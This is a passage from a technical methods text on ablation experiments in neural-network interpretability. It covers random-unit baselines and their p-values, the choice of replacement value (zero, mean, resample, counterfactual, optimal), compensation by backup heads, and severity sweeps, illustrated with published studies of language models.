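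### How many draws are enough

If the chosen units are no more important than others, the chosen set is in effect one more random draw, and its deficit is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the sets. With B random sets there are B + 1 places. If k of the random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the probability that it would rank so high by luck is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

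This is a Monte Carlo p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the more obvious k/B is wrong. It is too low by about 1/B, and it equals zero whenever the chosen set beats every draw, although a limited number of draws can't prove that no random set would do as much damage. In their genetics example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each gives about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those 30 survive any correction for the number of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula with the added ones is exact when the draws are all different and none repeats the original. If repeats are possible, the formula gives a value that is slightly too high, which is the safer error.

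With n draws, the lowest value the formula can give is 1/(n + 1). For 15 draws that is 1/16, or 0.0625, so a lesion that does more harm than all 15 random ones still misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used three random sets, so its lowest possible value is 0.25. *DV-Lens* made one random draw for each of 3,024 comparisons. The intervention succeeded in 30.82% of cases with the chosen columns and 3.13% with the random ones. This is good evidence of a difference on average, but with one draw each, the individual comparisons are only weakly supported.

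Testing several sets of units requires more random draws. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They used 12 versions of a scoring method to select the 100 heads that attend most to the relevant part of the picture. To test whether the model needed these heads, they blocked the heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, which becomes 0.57 when multiplied by 12 to correct for the number of tests. With 250 random sets, it is 0.004, or 0.048 after correction. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for two of the 12 selections, and both selections lowered the probability more than any random set did.

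They also forced the heads to attend to a particular part of the image and measured whether this moved the model towards the answer shown there. On a scale where zero means no effect, individual sets of random heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selections did significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads, one of which used a forcing experiment of this kind, had each compared their selection with only one random set. When random sets vary this much, a comparison with one of them provides almost no evidence that the selected heads have a larger effect than random heads.

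When Kadir and Sonntag blocked attention instead, nearly all the random sets scored close to zero, so a single draw would have been representative. But it takes several draws to find out how much random sets vary.

### Important for everything

A few units may also matter far more than all the others, a problem that drawing more random sets does not solve. Suppose that 10 of a network's 10,000 units are vital, and that losing any one of them lowers the score on every task by 20 points. A random lesion of 100 units misses all ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If an experimenter picks 100 units for arithmetic, and one of them is vital while the other 99 do nothing, this set will harm arithmetic, grammar, history and every other task more than about 90% of random sets do.

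If the chosen set contains two vital units, only about 4 random sets in 1,000 contain as many, so the p-value falls below 0.01 on every task. The test is working correctly, because the chosen units are more important than most. But an experimenter who tested only arithmetic might wrongly conclude that they are specific to arithmetic.

Real language models contain such units. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that were highly active on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 among about 1.2 million, and removing them reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Removing 90 random neurons lowered no score by more than about two points. Fewer than 1 in 100 random sets of that size would include any of the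 90. Removing random neurons from a single type of weight matrix also did little harm. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons crippled a model with 72 billion parameters.

Many selection methods are likely to pick up units like these because they favour high activity or a large effect on the output. An experimenter can check for this by removing from the chosen set any units that also rank near the top for unrelated tasks and repeating the ablation.

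Random lesions can also look specialised. In another of the models that Ji and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B, removing random neurons, as many as in its vital set of 126, had these effects:

| Benchmark | Intact score | After the random lesion |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 94.2% | 63.8% |
| Multilingual arithmetic (MGSM) | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 66.9% | 65.1% |

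If the 126 neurons had come from a mathematics localizer, this would have looked like a striking single dissociation. Several other models that do well on Math500 showed the same weakness, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solves only half of the problems, lost one point. This is probably because solving these problems takes a long chain of steps, and a small disturbance at any step can make the answer wrong. The experimenter should therefore measure the random sets on every task and compare differences between deficits, rather than the deficit on one task alone.

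Comparing the difference between tasks with that from random sets still favours destructive lesions. If one task is more fragile than another, a lesion that does a lot of general damage will produce a larger difference between them than a mild one. A chosen set containing vital units will therefore tend to show a larger difference than random sets. Removing that advantage requires a damage-matched baseline, in which the comparison lesions cause the same overall loss as the chosen lesion.

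Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured importance and specialisation separately and found that the results differed. They grouped units in several image networks into clusters based on strong connections or correlated activity. They then removed the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer, and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. With only 19 random sets, the p-value for a single cluster cannot fall below 0.05, so they pooled the results across clusters.

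More clusters than expected were unusually important. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing the typical cluster did roughly 13% to 52% more damage than removing the average random set, depending on how the units were clustered. In a similar network trained on a smaller dataset, a few clusters stood out, but removing the typical one did only about half to nine-tenths as much damage as removing random units.

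Hod and colleagues measured specialisation by how unevenly the damage fell on different classes of image. By this measure the clusters were hardly ever more specialised than random sets, and often less. The lesions therefore gave almost no support for dividing the networks by class. A cluster may still specialise in something many classes share, such as a texture, and the clusters did tend to respond strongly to a common visual pattern.

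### Attention heads for copying

In Huang's study of GPT-2 small, the selected heads easily passed the importance tests but failed on specialisation. In the copying task, the model is given four common words, then the first three again, and must produce the fourth. The comparison task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang used 100 copying examples to choose the five most important of the 144 heads, then tested those five on another 100.

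The intact model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums. Accuracy would have been a poor measure with one task near its ceiling and the other at its floor, so Huang used the log-probability of the right answer instead.

A random baseline would have offered little protection against the programming error that Huang corrected, because the faulty code would have applied the same wrong operation to the random heads. A list of heads chosen with that code might well still have beaten the random draws. Huang addressed this with automatic checks that the program zeroes the requested head's values and leaves all others unchanged.

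Huang disabled the heads one at a time and averaged the deficits, so the results in the table are averages per head. Once all 144 single-head deficits have been measured, drawing 1,000 random sets of five heads for the baseline, and another 1,000 from the same layers, requires no further runs of the model. But the results do not show what happens when all five heads are disabled together. The combined damage could be greater than the sum of the five deficits if the heads can compensate for one another.

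Huang repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model. The arithmetic deficits below are the copying deficits minus Huang's difference scores.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of heads | 144 | 72 |
| Intact accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Intact accuracy on arithmetic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Copying deficit, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying deficit, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
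| Copying deficit, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic deficit, chosen heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In both models, the chosen heads mattered far more for copying than random heads did. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind equalled them, which gives p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The ranking of heads was also almost the same on the examples used for choosing and for testing (a correlation of 0.974 in GPT-2 small), so the result does not depend on a lucky selection.

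The comparison with random sets supports specialisation in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, ablating the chosen heads harmed arithmetic two-thirds as much as copying. The difference of 0.139 is within the middle 90% of differences for random sets, which runs from −0.130 to 0.163. In Huang's larger rerun, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, ablating the chosen heads harmed copying six times as much as arithmetic, and no random set showed so large a difference.

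The DistilGPT2 result is evidence of selectivity, but addition is a weak comparison task because neither model can add. GPT-2 small typically gives the right sum a probability of about 0.0006, and DistilGPT2 does about as badly. A lesion that lowers this probability further has not destroyed any ability to add. The result therefore shows that DistilGPT2's copying heads matter more for copying than for a task the model fails anyway. A comparison with something the model does well, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, would be a much harder test, but Huang tried no other comparison task.

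### Attention heads for logic

A random baseline can lead to a different conclusion for each model even when the task and method stay the same. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how four models answer true-or-false questions, such as whether "not A or not B" holds when A is true and B is false. They ranked attention heads by how much replacing a head's output with its average reduced the model's support for the right answer. They sorted the important heads into three roles by where they attend: marking the boundaries between parts of the question, moving information within a part, and looking up the stated facts.

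To test the roles, Chen and colleagues removed the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads of each role on new questions. They compared the damage with that from random heads outside the selected group. The models behaved in three ways:

- In the two Qwen3 models, removing the heads of a role did severe damage, while removing random heads had little effect until the lesions became large.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads of any role soon brought accuracy down to the same low level, which hid any differences between the roles.
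- In Mistral-7B, removing the selected heads did severe damage, but so did removing random heads.

The Mistral result is surprising because the baseline was lenient. Chen and colleagues had assigned roles to more than 300 of the model's roughly 1,000 heads, so the random heads came from those that had ranked lower. Logical reasoning in Mistral may be spread over most of its heads, but the questions may also be part of the explanation. Mistral answered only 65% of them correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The experiments used only the questions that a model got right in both of two versions with opposite answers, which was 35% of them for Mistral and about 75% for the Qwen3 models. The questions kept for Mistral probably include more lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance can overturn. Repeating the test on questions that Mistral answers with high confidence would help separate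 the two explanations.

For the Qwen3 models, the baseline shows that the selected heads matter more for logic than other heads do. Chen and colleagues tested the lesions only on logic, so these heads could be just as important for grammar or arithmetic.

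## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

A random-unit baseline controls for the choice of units, but every lesion also requires choosing a value to replace each disabled unit's output. Later layers still compute with that value, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, has no null value for a component's output. Setting the output to zero can therefore do damage beyond removing the unit's contribution.

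### Five replacements

Let a(x) be the unit's activity on input x, let M(x) be the network's intact output, and let M(x, v) be its output after the experimenter sets the unit to v.

| Ablation | Value written | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the network do if the unit passes on nothing? |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs | How much does the task depend on the unit's changes from input to input? |
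| Resample | a(x′), for an input x′ drawn at random | How does the network do if the unit's activity belongs to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(x̃), where x̃ is the input paired with x and has a different correct answer | Does the unit carry what distinguishes x from its pair? |
| Optimal | The constant v that minimises the average of L(M(x, v), M(x)) | How well could the network do without the information in this unit? |

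In the last row, L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. In a transformer, this is equivalent to deleting the component, because each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias term.

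Papers use these names inconsistently. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "resample" for a randomly drawn input, as in the table. Li and Subramani use it for a paired counterfactual input, as do Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. *Circuit Condensation*, discussed below, calls the paired version "interchange ablation". Readers therefore have to check where the replacement values came from. A random arithmetic question may differ from the original in every number, while a paired question might differ in one digit.

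The choice of paired prompt also affects what the ablation tests. Many studies use a name task, in which the model should continue "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the paired prompt, or counterfactual input, largely defines the task. If it replaces one name with a random name, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it comes to produce a name. Some pairs remove the correct answer instead of changing it. Li and Janson fill the paired prompt with new, distinct names, so no name appears twice and nothing marks any name as the answer.

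### Two small examples

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions perfectly, and half of the right answers are "yes". A signal s inside the network equals +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no".

One unit's activity stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the question. The next layer adds this activity to s, which is +1 or −1, subtracts 5, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. After zero ablation the total is −4 or −6, so the network answers "no" to everything and its accuracy falls to 50%. After mean ablation the total is +1 or −1, and the network makes no mistakes. The network depends on the unit only for a constant of about 5, which a bias term could supply equally well. If grammar questions bypass this layer, zeroing the unit produces a clean single dissociation, even though the unit carries no information about any question.

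Another unit is always either −1 or +1, equally often. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes, and the effect of setting it to 0 depends on how the next layer uses it. If the unit supplies the signal s, then 0 favours neither answer and accuracy falls to chance, which is a fair measure of the lost information. But suppose s comes from elsewhere and the next layer multiplies it by the square of the unit's activity. The square is always 1, so the unit makes no difference to the answer, yet mean ablation turns the product into 0 and accuracy again falls to chance.

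The table gives the accuracy after each ablation:

| Replacement | Unit near 5 | Unit at ±1 that supplies the answer | Unit at ±1 whose square scales the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Resample | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Optimal | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Zero and mean ablation agree in the last column, but both are misleading, so agreement between them does not always mean the result is reliable. The middle column shows 0% because counterfactual ablation supplies the opposite answer every time, which is worse than supplying no answer.

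### Activity outside the normal range

Zeroing a unit does two things at once. If μ is the unit's mean, the change in its activity is

0 − a(x) = −(a(x) − μ) − μ

The first term removes the unit's variation across inputs, as mean ablation does. The second shifts the activation by the same amount on every input. For the unit near 5, the variation is at most 0.1 in either direction and the shift is 5, so practically all the damage comes from the shift. When μ is small compared with the unit's usual variation, zero and mean ablation are almost the same.

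Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They gave four language models true and false statements, each paired with a near-copy of the opposite truth value. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activities on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original, then setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

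λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to the midpoint, 5, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5, far past the neuron's value on the false one, and the false statement a dose of +5, which exaggerates the false signal. In the models, zero and mean ablation gave different doses on different prompts, so neither removed a fixed amount of signal.

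García-Carrasco and colleagues show that the choice between zero and mean ablation can change how much of a network looks important. They pruned GPT-2 small to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms, permanently removing each component whose ablation barely changed the output. For the same tolerance, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. They could remove about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but with mean ablation they removed 33% and the model still completed every acronym in their validation set. That smaller model kept two attention heads and all the MLP blocks. They suggest that zeroing makes more of the network look necessary because it pushes later components outside their usual range.

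Resampling avoids unusual values, but it still produces unusual combinations. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly every replacement puts the layer in a state that never occurred in training. An experimenter therefore can't reject a replacement just because the combination is new, since later layers may still process it correctly. Training the network with units randomly switched off would make zero a common value, but it would also make the network more likely to store the same information in several places, and the experimenter would be studying a different network.

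### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could do a task without a given component. They divide the harm from replacing a component's output into deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the network.

In their example, a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. Its loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact and ablated predictions, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's value with its value for the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions delete the same information, so the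 additional loss in the second case is due to spoofing.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson choose the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. They show that no replacement chosen independently of the current input, whether random or fixed, can do better. The expected loss of any such replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, where the paired input depends on the original and may reveal something about it.

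There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean on the task and, with the network's weights frozen, adjust it to bring the ablated predictions as close as possible to the intact ones. They fit separate constants for different positions in the prompt. If the later layers responded linearly and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the mean itself, so optimal ablation extends mean ablation to networks that respond nonlinearly. In the last column of the accuracy table, the best constant would be −1 or +1 instead of 0.

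They compared the methods on the name task by ablating each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

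For the median component, using a better constant than zero would have avoided almost nine-tenths of the damage. Counterfactual and optimal ablation nearly agree on that component, but counterfactual ablation does over eight times as much damage on average. A minority of components must account for the gap, probably those that carry the names, since the paired prompt gives them the wrong ones. The correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation is 0.590, so ranking components by zero ablation could select quite different ones from ranking them by counterfactual ablation.

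Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because a component that always carries a strong signal may have no neutral value. They also note that the fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task.

The best constant depends on the task, which also makes dissociations harder to test. If the experimenter fits one constant for arithmetic and another for grammar, each deficit is the least harm possible on that task, but the two deficits come from different lesions. Fitting one constant to a mixture of both tasks keeps the lesion the same, though the task with the larger losses will dominate the fit. Either way, the experimenter needs to test on examples that weren't used for fitting.

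Later researchers have mostly used optimal ablation to evaluate circuits. A circuit is a small set of components thought to perform a task, and researchers test it by keeping those components and ablating the rest of the network. Li and Janson found that small circuits had much lower loss under optimal ablation than under other methods. On the name task, the best circuit with 1,000 connections had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

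Mueller and colleagues found no such advantage when they used the methods to search for circuits. They first tested the name task in GPT-2 small, using an error score where 0 is best and random circuits get 0.75. One search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. This comparison favoured counterfactual ablation, because they also used it to score every circuit. They also learned the constants for optimal ablation once in advance, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit. Mueller and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered the connections of a known circuit in a model they had trained to contain it. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, counterfactual ablation came last by a small margin, with 0.73 against 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.78 for mean ablation.

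Zhang and colleagues scored a published circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task using three types of ablation. The circuit recovered 96% of the model's preference for the right name with mean ablation, 91% with optimal ablation and 64% with counterfactual ablation. But on prompts where the model chose the wrong name, the circuit made the same mistake 15% of the time with mean ablation, 10% with optimal ablation and 41% with counterfactual ablation. A replacement that preserves the model's correct answers may therefore remove much of what produces its errors.

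### The reference set for the mean

A mean always belongs to a particular set of inputs, and it keeps whatever those inputs have in common. Imagine a unit that equals 1 on every arithmetic question and 0 on every grammar question, so that it signals which kind of question the network is answering. The effect of mean ablation depends entirely on the reference set:

| Reference set | Value written | Change on arithmetic | Change on grammar |
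|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic only | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Grammar only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Each task's own inputs | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a grammar-only reference set, the lesion can harm arithmetic but cannot affect grammar, so the choice of reference set creates part of the dissociation. Giving each task its own mean makes the unit look irrelevant to both, although arithmetic may depend on it. A reference set with equal parts arithmetic and grammar disturbs both tasks by the same amount, so it is a sensible default for comparing them. Separate means are appropriate for finding which units distinguish one arithmetic problem from another.

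The reference set can also leak information about the answer. Prompts in Li and Janson's data vary in length, so an average for the last position of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own value. They avoid this by pooling the later positions. Zhang and colleagues computed means from prompts that the model gets wrong, and their circuit then reproduced more of the model's errors. Shifting the output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many, so the improvement is not evidence that the circuit captured how the errors arise.

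### Compensation by later layers

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablation can understate a unit's role because later layers compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

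Gong and colleagues search for such backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking heads by how much their effect grows. When they froze the identified heads at their outputs from the intact model, removing the name movers sharply reduced the margin, so these heads had evidently been compensating for the loss.

They describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some later units always push against the main signal, and when an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens with it. The two accounts make different predictions. A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal has largely gone, whereas a standing counterweight should change in proportion to the dose:

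contribution = constant + γλ

A negative γ marks a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues fitted this line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. It explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Of 81 later units or directions that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch within that range, at least for true-or-false judgements. The evidence is less complete for the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

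Either account creates a problem for dissociations. If arithmetic has no backups and grammar has several, a lesion that removes equally important parts of both will appear to affect only arithmetic. Freezing the later units at their intact values, as Gong and colleagues did, shows how much of the sparing comes from compensation. The eight backup heads are also relevant to the concern that optimal ablation may activate dormant mechanisms. Li and Janson thought a model was unlikely to contain many of these, because redundancy wastes capacity, but their main test case is a task with documented backups.

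### Grammatical agreement under two replacements

The most common check on the replacement value is to repeat a zero ablation with mean values, but the result can be harder to interpret than it looks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs to compare the size of every unit's activity on the two kinds of sentence, then set the 1% of units that differed most to zero. They used the other 500 pairs to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

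The selection was stable, in that 63% to 95% of the units chosen from one half of the pairs were also chosen from the other half, depending on the phenomenon. Different kinds of agreement, such as "the dog barks" and "these dogs", shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. The damage varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. It also depended on lesion size. With 5% of units zeroed instead of 1%, the loss was 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones.

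Kryvosheieva and colleagues then repeated the 1% ablation with a mean:

| Average fall in accuracy, in points | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero ablation | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean ablation | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

They conclude that the result holds up because ablating the selected units still causes more damage than ablating random ones. But the difference shrank by almost two-thirds, because the damage from ablating random units more than tripled.

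Across phenomena, the deficits from zero and mean ablation correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The means in the five models are within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two ablations were nearly identical and the high correlations are little evidence of robustness. In GPT-2 XL, the means are often well away from zero, so comparing the two ablations was a real test, and the results agreed only moderately.

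If the second ablation barely changed anything in the five models, then GPT-2 and Gemma account for nearly all of the extra damage from random units, about 29 points combined (an average of 4.14 points × 7 models). Those two models lost about 27 points combined when the selected units were ablated. So the two models where the replacement changed probably lost at least as much in total from random units as from selected ones.

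They also used an unusual mean, averaging over all units in all layers and writing that single number into every ablated unit. A unit with a normal activation near 5 would still have been pushed almost to zero, which mean ablation is supposed to prevent. Giving each unit its own mean would be a better test, and might well reduce the damage from ablating random units.

### When the choice changes a dissociation

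In some experiments, the choice of replacement hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied attention heads that let a model learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Zeroing the heads, replacing their activity with its mean, and replacing it with their activity on a matching ordinary sum all made the model stop adding the extra one and get every ordinary sum right. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that mean ablation had smaller effects than zero ablation on factual recall in GPT-2 small, but both methods ranked the same component first and agreed on the direction of the main contrasts. The choice matters even less when researchers lesion weights instead of activities. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average of their matrix gave nearly the same results as zeroing them, because those averages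 are close to zero.

If a new replacement multiplies all the deficits from one lesion by the same factor, it cannot change which task that lesion harms more. It can still remove a crossover, which depends on comparing two lesions. Suppose the units in lesion 1 have means near zero and those in lesion 2 do not, so that switching from mean to zero ablation doubles the deficits from lesion 2 alone:

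| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lesion 1, either method | 20 | 10 |
| Lesion 2, mean ablation | 15 | 25 |
| Lesion 2, zero ablation | 30 | 50 |

Zero and mean ablation both give a double dissociation by the usual definition. Mean ablation also gives a crossover, since lesion 1 is worse for task A and lesion 2 is worse for task B. With zero ablation, lesion 2 is worse for both tasks, so a single shared resource could explain the results.

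The replacement can reverse a lesion's own pattern when it affects the two tasks differently. It affects them differently if zeroing adds a constant shift to only one task, or if the mean is computed over inputs from only one. In counterfactual ablation, if the arithmetic pairs reverse the right answer and the grammar pairs only remove it, the same loss of information can lower arithmetic accuracy to 0% but grammar accuracy only to chance. The experimenter should build both sets of pairs the same way.

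The choice of replacement value probably matters more for large lesions. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that mattered for a prediction, the three standard replacements gave results within seven points of one another. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports results consistent with greater sensitivity when more connections are ablated. Two of its circuits for completing Python documentation, built using counterfactual ablation, scored zero under mean ablation, while one in another model still scored 0.92.

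Han and colleagues lesioned 0.1% of neurons, which is at the safer end of this range, and got similar results with three replacements. Li and Subramani also repeated their circuit tests with mean ablation. Before relying on such a repeat, an experimenter can divide each unit's mean by its standard deviation. If the ratios are close to zero, mean ablation will add almost nothing to the zero-ablation result, and resampling is the more informative second test. The random units also need to be ablated with the new replacement, as the grammar experiment showed.

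## Varying the severity of the lesion

After choosing the units and a replacement value, the experimenter decides how much to remove. A dissociation may hold at only one lesion size, so a severity sweep repeats the lesion at several strengths and measures every task at each one.

### Reading two curves together

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists five ways of damaging a network to varying degrees: disabling a share of its units, cutting a share of its connections, adding random noise to its weights, adding noise to the activity of its units, and multiplying all its weights by a factor below one. Each has a single setting that controls severity. In a targeted lesion, this setting is usually the share of units removed from the top of a ranking. Han and colleagues, for example, raised it from 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

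Random damage of a given severity can fall in many places, so experimenters average over many lesions at each level. The average can differ sharply from individual results. In *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999), researchers made 1,000 random lesions in each of their networks. On average, a network showed a double dissociation between living and non-living things only if it had a modular structure. But the researchers could also find a double dissociation in the network without modules by picking out rare lesions.

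A single graph plots score against lesion severity, with a curve for each task. These are the performance-resource curves described earlier, read from right to left. If the two tasks have the same starting score and the same chance level, their curves meet at both ends, because a light enough lesion leaves both scores unchanged and a heavy enough one reduces both to chance. Any dissociation can therefore appear only at intermediate severities.

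Guest and colleagues multiplied all the connection weights by the same factor in a network trained to carry out the steps of making coffee and tea. The network failed at coffee once the factor dropped below 0.88, but at tea only below 0.49. Between those values, the lesion produced a clean single dissociation, disrupting coffee-making and sparing tea-making, even though it did not target any particular connections. An experimenter who tested only 0.9 or only 0.4 would have missed the dissociation.

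The advantage of selected units over random ones can also shrink with larger lesions, as it did in the grammar experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues when the lesions grew from 1% to 5% of units.

The usual ways of reducing a sweep to one number lose information. Guest and colleagues calculate the area between the two curves, which is positive where one task is less impaired and negative where the other is. If the curves cross, the positive and negative areas can cancel, leaving a total near zero despite a large gap in each direction. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses the largest gap in each direction instead. This shows when the advantage reverses, but the largest of twenty noisy gaps will usually be above zero even if the tasks are equally robust. It is safer to show the whole curves and to confirm the largest gap with new lesions of the same severity.

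### Equal size and equal damage

Two lesions of equal size can still differ in how destructive they are. A sweep makes it possible to match them by overall damage instead:

1. Choose a third measure, such as reading comprehension, on which both lesions cause a steady decline.
2. Sweep both lesions, measuring the third task and the two target tasks at every size.
3. Find the size at which each lesion causes the same loss on the third task, estimating between neighbouring sizes if necessary.
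4. Compare the two target tasks at those sizes, using fresh examples.
5. Repeat the comparison at several levels of loss.

These invented results, in percentage points, show why the sizes may need to differ:

| Units disabled | Share removed | Loss on the third task | Arithmetic deficit | Grammar deficit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen for arithmetic | 1% | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Chosen for arithmetic | 2% | 10 | 30 | 8 |
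| Chosen for grammar | 1% | 10 | 14 | 25 |

When each lesion removes 1% of units, the grammar lesion does more harm to both tasks, so it could just be more severe. When each lesion lowers the score on the third task by 10 points, the arithmetic lesion does more harm to arithmetic (a 30-point drop against 14) and less to grammar (8 against 25), a crossover that does not appear when the lesions are matched by size.

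This argument extends the earlier proof about crossovers. Suppose all three tasks depend on one resource, and let h(r) be the score on the third task when an amount r of the resource remains. If h always rises with r, then h(r₁) = h(r₂) only when r₁ = r₂. Two lesions that cause the same loss on the third task must therefore leave the same amount of the resource, and the scores on arithmetic and grammar must match too. So any reliable difference on either target task is evidence against a single resource, even without a crossover.

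This argument fails if scores on the third task do not change with severity over part of the range. Guest and colleagues describe an example from work by Lambon Ralph and colleagues, who matched the severity of each network lesion to a patient's score on a test of pairing words with pictures. One patient in each of the two groups had a perfect score, so many severities, including no damage at all, could have matched these patients.

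The third task must also depend equally on both sets of units. If it consisted of word problems full of numbers, a small arithmetic lesion would produce the 10-point loss, and the experimenter would be comparing a light arithmetic lesion with a heavy grammar lesion. Repeating the match with an unrelated third task would help expose this imbalance.

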